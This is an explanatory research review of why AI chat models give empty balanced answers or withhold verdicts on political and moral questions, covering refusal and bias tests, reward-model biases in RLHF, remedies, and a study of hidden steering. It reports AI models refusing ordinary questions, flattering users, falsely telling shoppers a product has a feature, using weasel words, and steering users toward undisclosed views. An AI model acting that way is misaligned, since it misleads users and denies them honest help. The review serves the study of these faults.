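That comparison is uneven because only five models answered questions on all 107 issues. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini answered questions on ten, and the researchers had excluded topics on which refusal was Claude Opus 4's most common response. The GPT and Grok models were therefore never asked the questions most likely to make them refuse. The contrast with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two Llama models and Claude 3.5 Haiku is more convincing because they answered the full set. Anthropic also makes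 Haiku, so the refusals can't be a trait of all its models from that period.

Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 to refuse on purpose. The topics fit that explanation, since gun control and reparations are the kind of "hot-button issues" on which Anthropic later wrote that Claude should keep its opinions to itself. The model readily took sides on less heated matters, such as abolishing the US penny, which it almost always favored. Its close successor, Claude Opus 4.1, hedged about the basic rights of only a few groups. Together, the two results suggest a model that was reticent about disputed politics and fairly firm about accepted rights, which is roughly what Anthropic says it wants.

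Claude Opus 4 stopped refusing when the prompt included arguments about the issue, even when there were equally many on each side. Balanced arguments give a model little reason to prefer A to B, so the refusals probably weren't due to a lack of evidence. More likely, the model had learned to refuse political questions asked on their own, and the added text made the prompt look like a different task. A user who pasted in two newspaper columns on gun control could have got the model to choose a side when it would otherwise have refused.

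A low refusal rate also doesn't show that a model gives verdicts in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 might choose B when forced to choose, but only list considerations when a user simply asks what it thinks about gun control. A forced choice can reveal which way a model leans, but it rules out the kind of reply in which vacuous balance occurs.

### Two tests that disagree about GPT

Two 2026 tests that let models answer more freely seem to contradict each other. The Washington Post put political questions to six models in June. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments and one reply contained only right-leaning arguments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) gives the same overall picture of the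 two companies' models.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse for OpenAI. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 political proposals, far more than any of the other five models tested. The Swedish team took most of the proposals from online quizzes that match voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing it, and the six models produced about 148,000 texts in late July and August, before Sweden's September election.

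The table compares the two tests. Each Swedish figure is the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were of the type named. The prompts for those texts didn't call the proposal a good or a bad idea.

| Company | Washington Post: replies with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: mostly neutral texts | Sweden: mostly texts with only supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 proposals (GPT Chat Latest) | 2 proposals |
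| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) | 38 |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21 |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 50 |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 appear under the same name in both tests. DeepSeek's model was one-sided in both, so its results agree quite well. The tests conflict mainly on OpenAI, and the two teams may not have tested the same OpenAI model. "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to different versions over time, and the Swedish team used the version dated 5 May 2026.

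The length of the replies may explain some of the difference. The Washington Post limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, while the Swedish texts could run to several hundred. A model with room for one or two sentences may drop an opposing argument that it would have included in a longer reply. But the limit didn't force models to be one-sided, since Gemini nearly always included both sides.

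The tasks also differed. The Washington Post asked models political questions, whereas Bruinsma and colleagues asked for essays, tweets, speeches, news articles and policy briefs. One task was to write 30 possible perspectives on a proposal, and another was simply to explain it. A neutral explanation of a wealth tax isn't evasive, because nobody asked whether the tax was a good idea. Some of GPT's neutral texts were probably what the user would have wanted.

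On the other hand, some of the prompts that the team classed as neutral invited support, such as their own example of an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This wording may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. It also makes GPT's result more striking, because GPT often stayed neutral where other models argued for the proposal.

GPT took sides when a prompt asked it to. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, 83.3% of GPT's texts supported the proposal, and when the prompt called it a bad idea, 98.0% opposed it. This fits OpenAI's policy of treating objectivity as a default that users can change. The Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy, which fits that policy much less well, because OpenAI had used that question in its Model Spec to illustrate a reply that takes no side.

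The two tests also sorted replies differently. If a model supported a wealth tax but warned that some owners would move their money abroad, The Washington Post would probably have put the reply in the two-sided group, because it contains an argument from each side. Bruinsma and colleagues would have labelled it "mostly pro", a separate category from neutral. Their neutral label also covered descriptive or unclear texts, even those with no arguments. A high score for Gemini in one test and for GPT in the other could therefore reflect different kinds of reply.

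Nobody has published a test that separates these explanations. A researcher could run one by giving a single GPT model the Washington Post's questions with and without the word limit, then scoring all the replies by both methods. Until someone does this, neither result supports a general claim that GPT is evasive or that it is opinionated.

Both tests have other weaknesses. Bruinsma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the texts, and hadn't finished checking a sample of 540 labels against human judgement. The Decoder points out that sorting answers into left and right is too simple when one of the positions conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. For example, when the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy, and that reply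 would have improved its score for balance.

Both teams also tested models without a user's history. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that regular use is different, because earlier conversations can influence later answers. A model can be in the political middle and still write one-sided texts. DeepSeek, one of the five models in the headline, wrote mostly one-sided texts on 38 proposals. A model that supported both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax" would be somewhere near the centre of Swedish politics without writing a single balanced text.

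### Who gets the kidney

Models sometimes choose even when they are allowed not to. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people and models chose which of two patients would get a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In one version, they could flip a coin instead.

People used the coin across most of the cases, while models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. Models still rarely declined to choose when the coin was replaced with other ways of declining, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

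Models also agreed with themselves more than people agreed with one another. When no coin was offered, 17% of people's choices went to the less popular patient in each pair, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of models' choices. Comparing one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people exaggerates the contrast, since a single person asked the same question 60 times might be consistent too. Comparing how often people and models used the coin is fairer, because each person could decide whether to use it.

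The models date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged for more groups than any other model on basic rights. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never refused to choose in the forced choices on American politics, where neutrality was not allowed, but it was the most hesitant model on the kidney questions, which offered neutrality as one of the answers.

The topic probably matters too. A choice between two invented patients isn't part of any party's programme, so a company trying not to look partisan has no reason to train its model to avoid making one. But the choice is morally harder than many political questions on which models give balanced lists. If models held back because a question was difficult, they should have flipped the coin more often.

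The researchers also tried to teach four models with downloadable weights to hesitate, by training them on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people, some of whom had flipped the coin. The models had never flipped it before training. Afterwards they flipped it often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

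Part of this is unavoidable, because people differ and a model can't always predict what a particular person will do. But the result shows that training can change how often a model abstains without teaching it when to abstain. A company could match its model's abstention rate to people's and still have a model that abstained on easy cases and gave verdicts on hard ones.

### Four ways to score the same reply

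How often models withhold a verdict depends on the model, the topic and the form of the question, so a single percentage for "AI models" would hide these differences. Claude Opus 4 refused to choose on gun control but not on the penny, and stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged on elections but not on torture.

Even a reliable percentage for one model on one topic wouldn't show how many of its answers were vacuous. The table shows how four of the scoring methods would probably label three invented replies to the question of whether Sweden should introduce a wealth tax.

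| Invented reply | Javed and colleagues | Triedman and Shmatikov | Washington Post | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supporters say it would reduce inequality. Critics say it would drive money abroad." | Hedged | No choice | Both sides | Neutral |
| "If you mainly want revenue, tax land, which owners can't move abroad. If you object to huge fortunes in themselves, a wealth tax makes sense even if it raises little." | Hedged | No choice | Both sides | Neutral |
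| "Yes, but only on large fortunes, because some owners will move their money abroad." | Hedged | Chose a side | Both sides | Mostly pro |

Every method gives the bare list and the informative reply the same label, although only the informative reply would help someone decide. Two of the methods also group the verdict with the bare list, because the verdict mentions a drawback. These methods weren't designed to find vacuous answers. Javed and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether models support everyone's rights equally, so any mention of an opposing view was worth counting.

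The labels could still be a first step toward identifying vacuous answers. Someone could take GPT's neutral texts on 77 Swedish proposals, set aside those written for tasks that called for neutrality, such as news articles and summaries, and apply the tests for vacuous balance to the rest.

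## What in training produces balanced lists

A company that wants its model to stay out of politics can train it to withhold verdicts. That would explain why the model doesn't say whether it supports a wealth tax, but not why it also leaves out how much money such a tax might raise or which values would favour it, since a neutral reply can include both. Vacuous balance may therefore need two explanations, one for the missing verdict and another for the missing facts and values.

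The best evidence that companies deliberately trained their models not to take a position comes from the companies' own documents. The evidence that they made the answers empty by accident comes mostly from experiments on reward models, which score a chat model's replies during RLHF.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Raters look at two replies to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

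probability that the rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater chooses A. If A is 0.2 ahead, the chance is 55%, and if A is 2 ahead, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

The reward model is trained on which reply a rater preferred, but usually not on the reason. Suppose a rater prefers a reply on rent control because it explains the effect on new construction, and that reply also happens to use bullet points. If this happens often enough, the reward model will start scoring replies with bullet points higher.

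Raters can also reward only the replies they are shown. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven collections of ratings to find out how the paired replies differed. In one of these, PRISM, people talked about values with 21 models, and the replies differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. If both replies to a question about rent control only list considerations, the rater's choice can't teach a model to weigh those considerations.

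### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

When developers train the chat model against these scores, they usually add a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for the best possible outcome of such training. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

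new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ 0.1)

The 0.1 is a setting that controls how hard training pushes towards high scores, and a smaller value means a harder push. In this invented example, 20% of a model's answers to policy questions are vague at the start of training, and the reward model scores vague answers 0.2 higher than specific ones. Only the difference in scores matters, so we can set the score for specific answers to 0.

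| Type of answer | Starting share | Reward | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 20% | 0.2 | e² ≈ 7.39 | 1.48 | 65% |
| Specific | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 35% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 2.28, gives the final shares. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means raters would choose the vague answer 55 times in 100. Such a slight preference would be easy to miss in the ratings, but it more than triples the share of vague answers.

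The result depends heavily on the setting. At 0.2 instead of 0.1, about 40% of answers would end up vague, and at 0.05 about 93% would. It also depends on how many answers were vague before this training. If 1% were, the same training would raise that to about 7%. Earlier stages of training still matter because optimisation makes an existing tendency more common.

Real rewards vary between answers, and a few vague answers with very high scores could dominate under strong optimization pressure even if vague answers scored worse on average. Real training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues tested its main prediction on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they used a reward model to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30%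 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

The mathematics applies equally to vagueness, provided that reward models really do favour it.

### Do reward models prefer vague answers?

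*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers to vary five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, any difference in their scores was less likely to come from general polish. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged which version was better.

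The researchers call an answer vague when it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In one of their examples, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces deep body fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one just lists weight, body composition, health and well-being. The bare list on student debt similarly mentions struggling borrowers, the economy and inequality without explaining any of them.

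The reward models scored the answer with more list structure higher 89.5% of the time, and people largely made the same choice. The reward models also scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, but people chose it much less often. On the pairs with a vague answer, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's slightly more than half the time.

The preference for lists probably comes from the raters. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one reply was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The cause of vagueness is less clear, but Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. This would apply to the bare list on student debt, since it is hard to dispute that supporters expect cancellation to boost the economy.

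An important limit of the vagueness test is that its questions were about research on language technology, such as how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The team chose scientific questions because they call for precise detail, so a preference for vague answers is clearly a fault. But breadth is partly a virtue in answers to moral and policy questions. A reply on assisted dying that examined only the risk of pressure on patients, however deeply, would be specific but incomplete. Three of the researchers also judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge, and ordinary users might have been more forgiving. The 61% is therefore evidence of a general weakness in reward models, but it doesn't measure how they score answers about wealth taxes.

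A small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to prefer lists. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every reply containing a list from a set of ratings and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time, close to neutral. When they added pairs in which the reply with a list won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the preference rose to 77.5%. Chat models trained with biased reward models used more lists. The effect was stronger when the chat model kept writing new replies during training and having them scored, because it could keep finding what scored well.

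Bullet points make it easy to leave out words such as "because" and "unless", which show how one consideration bears on another. A list can still weigh its items against each other.

### Why doubt loses points and vagueness may not

An earlier finding that a reward model penalised expressions of doubt seems at odds with the idea that reward models favour vague answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, followed by the beginnings of possible answers. Plain statements such as "It's…" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt such as "I think it's…" −1.86. The human ratings behind the model showed a milder version of the same bias, with raters choosing text that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain text.

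The two findings are compatible because a vague answer need not contain any doubt. These invented replies to a question about a wealth tax show the difference:

> Supporters argue that a wealth tax would reduce inequality. Critics argue that it would drive money abroad.

> I lean towards a wealth tax, but I'm not sure how many owners would move their money abroad.

The bare list contains two plain, true statements about what people argue. The tentative verdict gives a view and expresses uncertainty about it, which is the kind of wording that lost points in the test on capitals. A reward model with both biases could prefer the list, even though it is less honest about uncertainty.

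Questions about capital cities are a poor stand-in for moral questions, though, because doubt about the capital of Mauritania shows only that the speaker doesn't know it, whereas raters may welcome some doubt about euthanasia. A penalty on doubt also doesn't favour a bare list over a blunt verdict, because "Yes, tax them" expresses no doubt either. The penalty helps explain why tentative verdicts might be rare, but not why models would produce bare lists.

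An experiment by Liang and colleagues found that RLHF made an AI shopping assistant both less likely to admit ignorance and more likely to use weasel words. In some tests, the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, treated the answer as unknown in 62.3% of these cases before RLHF and in only 9.7% afterwards. After RLHF, it told the customer that the product had the feature in 84.5% of them. The use of weasel words in the shopping tests rose by 26.8%.

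### Weasel words in political answers

Liang and colleagues also tested models on 3,000 political prompts that asked for opinions. An AI judge found weasel words, such as "many experts say", in 36% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% of those from GPT-4o mini, with the other models in between. Weasel words were the most common of the four faults they measured in political answers. The models were already fully trained, so the figures don't show which stage of training was responsible.

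To isolate the effect of RLHF, the team compared two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF. On a wider set of political prompts that also covered human rights and conspiracy theories, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. This is the most direct evidence that RLHF can make political answers emptier, but it is modest. The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini have long had successors. The RLHF in this experiment also rewarded immediate user satisfaction, while companies may now reward other things as well.

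Weasel words are also only a rough sign of vacuous balance. A reply could attribute a claim to "some economists" and then explain why their evidence is weak. That reply would count towards the 83% but could still help the user.

### What raters reward on controversial topics

Movva and colleagues come closest to measuring what raters want from answers to normative questions. A program finds the main features on which paired replies differ, and a language model describes each feature in words. They then calculate how much a feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. The table gives four results from PRISM.

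| Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Gives substantive information when asked about abortion | +11 points |
| Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |

These raters disliked both a model that declined to give an opinion and one that gave a firm opinion. A bare list of considerations could avoid both penalties because it engages with the topic in a neutral tone without stating a view or mentioning that it is withholding one. Anthropic's preferred reply, in which Claude openly declines to share its view, would risk the largest penalty in the table.

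An informative balanced reply would avoid the penalties just as well, and PRISM's ratings don't show whether raters would prefer it. The figures are also correlations, so something else about the replies may have put raters off. Still, training a model on these ratings unchanged would teach it to sound neutral and do little to make it useful.

Other groups of raters wanted different things. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. Raters for an early Anthropic dataset marked down replies that deflected or expressed uncertainty by 14 points. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare models, headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances had no significant effect. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who combine such datasets may be mixing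 contradictory signals. The evidence doesn't support the simple explanation that models learned to give empty answers because people like them.

### Policies, prompts and commercial caution

Written guidelines can influence training directly. Anthropic has Claude use its constitution to write practice conversations, produce replies that fit the constitution's values, and rank possible replies, all of which can be used to train later models. If Anthropic asks for reticence on abortion in the constitution, the training data can contain thousands of reticent replies. A habit that began this way would be the result of a policy, even though no person wrote the individual replies.

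Anthropic also argues that publishing the constitution lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. By that standard, Claude's reluctance to give an opinion on abortion is intended, while a vague list on student debt that leaves out clear evidence is a failure. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the reply it approved on taxing the wealthy was close to a bare list. A model that learned from that example would be following the company's guidance, so policy could explain some of the missing substance too.

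Replacing human raters with AI doesn't guarantee better rankings. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers, and the models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. If a current model has the same weakness, it could follow a rule about balance and still rank the emptier of two balanced replies higher.

System prompts can change answers without any training, by limiting their length or by giving the model conflicting goals. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, all four faults they measured became more common. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weasel words rose by 13.9%. The scenarios mostly involved advice on products and services, but a business that deploys a chatbot could easily create the same conflict by telling it to protect the brand.

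Commercial caution is the hardest of these causes to document. Companies have an obvious reason to avoid answers that anger many of their customers, but that doesn't prove they trained models to be vague. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that all 20 models it tested strongly avoided questions asking for ethical judgements when they could answer other kinds. They also avoided requests to recommend a product or service. Fear of political controversy wouldn't explain that, so the models may be reluctant to recommend things in general. But a company might also want neutrality about products, and a model's choice of questions doesn't show how it would answer the ones it avoids.

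### How to tell a policy from a side effect

Claude Opus 4's refusals were concentrated on heated political topics, which suggests that they came from a policy. Such a policy doesn't explain the detached analysis that Claude models wrote on *MoReBench*'s moral dilemmas, so that detachment looks more like a side effect of training.

Better evidence could come from models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. *OLMo 3.1 32B* is one such model. It goes from pre-training to supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, then to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, and finally to reinforcement learning. Researchers have used these copies to find where other habits begin:

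- *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers. The share of OLMo's answers that matched the most popular answer among all the models rose from 23% to 54% during supervised fine-tuning, which did more than any later stage to make its answers conventional.
- *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how far a user's stated opinion pulled the model towards agreement. In OLMo the effect rose most sharply during DPO, from 19 to 42 points.

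Neither study measured vacuous balance, but a researcher could use the same copies to find out when it appears, by asking each one about wealth taxes and phone bans and scoring how often the answers list considerations without weighing them. A jump during supervised fine-tuning would point to the example answers, and a jump during DPO would point to the ratings. The results might not carry over to the leading commercial models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent ones resist some leading questions in a way that the open models did not at any stage of training, which suggests that their training includes a step the open recipes lack.

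Timing alone wouldn't identify the cause, because guidelines can influence both the examples and the ratings. A sharper test would have reward models score two equally neutral replies about the wealth tax, one a bare list and the other informative. A rule against taking sides wouldn't favor either. If the reward models still scored the bare list higher, and people preferred the informative reply, the missing substance would be a side effect of training on the models' scores. If they scored the informative reply higher, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps the examples or a system prompt. Outsiders can run this test on open reward models, but only the companies can run it on their private ones.

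Policy changes could also help identify what produces balanced lists. If models trained after OpenAI's October 2026 revision gave just as few verdicts but weighed considerations more often, the style guidance that the revision retired would be a possible cause of the earlier lists. OpenAI changes many things between models, so it would have to train two versions that differed only in that guidance to be sure.

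On present evidence, policy is the better explanation for why models withhold verdicts on heated political questions. The lack of substance in their answers looks more like a side effect, because both companies' rules call for evidence and strong arguments, while reward models have tended to favor broad, thin answers. This second conclusion is less certain because the tests behind it used research questions and older models.

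### Retraining reward models, and other remedies

The most promising remedy is to correct the pairs of replies used to train reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither reply was vague and had GPT-4o make the losing reply vague, so that the reward model would learn to score vagueness lower. Training on 1,000 such pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people's judgments about vagueness by 23 percentage points and their preference for vague answers by about 30 points. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement about list structure and sycophancy appeared to rise slightly, though by less than the margin of error.

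The team trained only reward models and didn't use them to train a chat model, so the experiment didn't test whether users would have received better answers. A version for normative questions would also need different pairs. A developer could take an informative reply on the wealth tax, have a model remove everything that connects or weighs the arguments, and label the stripped version as the worse reply. Since neither reply takes a side, this training would be compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on neutrality.

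Deleting the problematic data is less effective. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold text or a list, they lost 57% of their data and the reward model got worse at judging quality. They had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for format. Training pushes the effect of lists into the format score, and developers then use only the quality score. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54% with almost no loss of quality. The same method may be harder to apply to missing reasons, which a program can't count as easily as bullet points.

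Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the behaviour more common. In the invented example above, that penalty is 0.2, which cancels the vague answers' advantage and keeps their share at 20%. Reducing the share below 20% would require a larger penalty. The method needs a reliable way to detect the behaviour, and a chat model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector flagged the phrase "critics argue", for example, the model could switch to "opponents believe".

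In tests by Liang and colleagues, asking models to reason before they answered reduced weasel words in most models but increased empty rhetoric, by 20.9% in GPT-4o mini. These were older models simply told to think first, so the result may not apply to current models that learn to reason during training.

Removing one fault can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised a small Llama model for long replies. Its replies became shorter, but it sounded more confident and got more trivia questions wrong. The researchers reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved to another feature.

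A penalty on bare lists could go wrong in a similar way. The easiest way for a model to stop listing considerations might be to give rash verdicts or agree with whatever the user seems to think. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a model's replies after the new training and tracking several faults at once. For vacuous balance, a developer would need to count rash verdicts, false claims and sycophantic answers as well as bare lists, before and after adding the penalty.

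## Whether a model that withholds its view still steers the user

A model that withholds its verdict still puts one argument first, leaves some facts out, and attaches more caveats to some points than to others. If those choices consistently favour one side, users could come to lean that way without reading an opinion. The argument for leaving the verdict to the user depends on this happening rarely, or mattering less than an open verdict would.

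### Telling the model's side from the user's

*Advising or Convincing?*, the November 2026 study that asked six models about student debt, tests this assumption most directly. *Advising or Convincing?* uses 220 questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far people should trust AI. The researchers wrote two opposing one-sentence answers to each question. They then put it to every model in four ways, starting a fresh conversation each time:

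- **Forced choice:** the model has to come down on one side. Its usual pick over six attempts counts as the model's own side.
- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for one of the answers.
- **Discussion:** the user says that someone has asked them the question, mentions leaning towards one answer, and asks for help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user has to make the decision personally, again leans towards one answer, and asks for the same help.

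Two AI judges scored the replies from +4 (full support for the model's own side) to −4 (full support for the other side), with 0 meaning no net support for either. The judges' scores were within one point of each other 97.7% of the time.

Two numbers then describe how a model handles a question. Call the score A when the user leans towards the model's own side, and B when the user leans against it:

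own influence = (A + B) ÷ 2

ask influence = (A − B) ÷ 2

Own influence measures how far the replies favour the model's side, whatever the user's view. Ask influence measures how far they shift toward the user's view. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's forced-choice answer was that asking a friend how much rent they pay is acceptable. Its replies scored +1.5 for a user who agreed and +2 for a user who disagreed. Own influence is therefore (1.5 + 2) ÷ 2, or 1.75, and ask influence is (1.5 − 2) ÷ 2, or −0.25. Both replies favoured the model's side, and the reply to the user who disagreed favoured it slightly more.

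The table compares this with another real pair of replies and three invented ones.

| Replies | A | B | Own influence | Ask influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: the model backs whatever the user favours | +4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 on cancelling student debt | +4 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on asking about rent | +1.5 | +2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Invented: the model leans its own way but bends to the user | +3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
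| Invented: the model supports neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly even reply with no verdict falls in the last row. A bare list and an informative balanced reply would both score zero, so these scores can show whether a reply leans but not whether its balance is vacuous. A reply without a verdict can still score above or below zero if its arguments support one side more than the other.

### What the six models did

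When users asked for advocacy, all six models argued either side at almost full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and own influence was close to zero. The companies' paired-prompt tests mostly check this ability rather than how a model responds when someone asks for help with a decision.

In discussion, the models behaved very differently from one another. These are the averages for the public policy questions:

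| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

In conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer each withheld a verdict in about 88% of their policy replies, and Muse did not state a view as its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with only 4% for Sonnet. A user who reads a balanced reply from either model can't tell whether the model has a strong preference.

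Muse's preference, though, had no measurable influence on its policy replies (0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Sonnet's influence of 0.31 is distinguishable from zero but small, since the judges gave a full point for "slight" support. So on political questions, a model can pick a side firmly when forced and still write replies that, by this measure, hardly favour that side.

Sonnet's replies also favoured its own side about as much as Ministral's replies, which usually did reach a verdict. The two differed mainly in ask influence. Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 mostly reinforced whatever the user already thought, whereas Sonnet and Muse mostly didn't. This suggests that withholding a verdict protects users from hearing their own opinion repeated more than it protects them from the model's opinion, though other differences between the models could explain the contrast.

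There was more resistance in advice cases, where the user had to decide. Ask influence fell by about half a point on average in these cases, while own influence stayed about the same.

Every model's replies favored its own side more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on policy. Some of that steering is welcome. In one dilemma, an executive can secretly read a competitor's confidential plans before making an investment. Sonnet's replies scored +4 in favor of not using the plans, whichever way the user leaned, and a reply that supported neither side would have been worse. Steering people away from using stolen information doesn't impose a controversial opinion on them, even though the study classes its moral dilemmas as highly ambiguous.

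### How often the replies reveal a side

Two AI classifiers also checked whether each reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly and whether it stated a view as the model's own. In discussion, 46% of replies were one-sidedly critical when the user disagreed with the model's forced choice, and 16% were when the user agreed. Of all the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view.

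That 85% includes some replies that clearly take a side. When users asked Grok about student debt, every reply began with "No". These replies count as undisclosed because Grok didn't present the verdict as its own opinion, but that matters little to readers, who can still see the verdict and argue with it.

Sonnet's preference is harder to detect in its replies about where a small team should keep its code. Under forced choice, Sonnet preferred one shared store to several separate ones. In discussion, it offered to "pressure-test" whichever idea the user favored. But it told the user who wanted separate stores why they suit small teams badly, and told the user who wanted a shared one about its advantages. The two replies scored +2.5 and +2 in favor of Sonnet's preference. Either user could reasonably have thought the model was just being thorough.

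Sonnet still disclosed a view most often of the six, in 42% of its critical replies, compared with 9% for GPT-5.6 and none for Muse. It pushed at least as hard in the replies that disclosed a view as in those that didn't.

### Looking for the position inside the model

The researchers also looked inside Ministral, Qwen and Muse, the three models whose weights they could download. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that makes a prediction from a weighted sum of these numbers. They used this method to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether the answer the user leaned towards matched the model's forced choice.

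On policy questions, the probe correctly identified Ministral's own side 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. Ministral follows the user's lean more closely than the other models do, so its replies hardly showed its own side, but its activations still contained information about it. A probe fitted to discussion prompts also worked on advocacy and advice prompts, and one fitted to four subjects worked on the fifth.

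A probe can find information that has no effect on the reply, so the researchers tested whether changing the activations would change what the model wrote. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it agreed with the user and when it disagreed, then pushed the activations in that direction, away from the model's own side. At full strength, the push was three times the size of that difference. Qwen's discussion replies went from an average of +1.29, in favour of its own side, to −1.76. Ministral's also reversed. A push of the same size in a random direction left the replies almost unchanged. A push in the original direction made almost no difference to advocacy, where the models already argued whatever the user requested.

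This is good evidence that the position can affect advice, but it comes mostly from models that usually give a verdict. Muse was the only abstaining model whose internals the researchers could examine, because Sonnet's weights aren't public. Muse had the weakest probe results and barely changed when the researchers intervened on it. There is therefore little evidence that a hidden position affects the replies of the two models that usually give no policy verdict.

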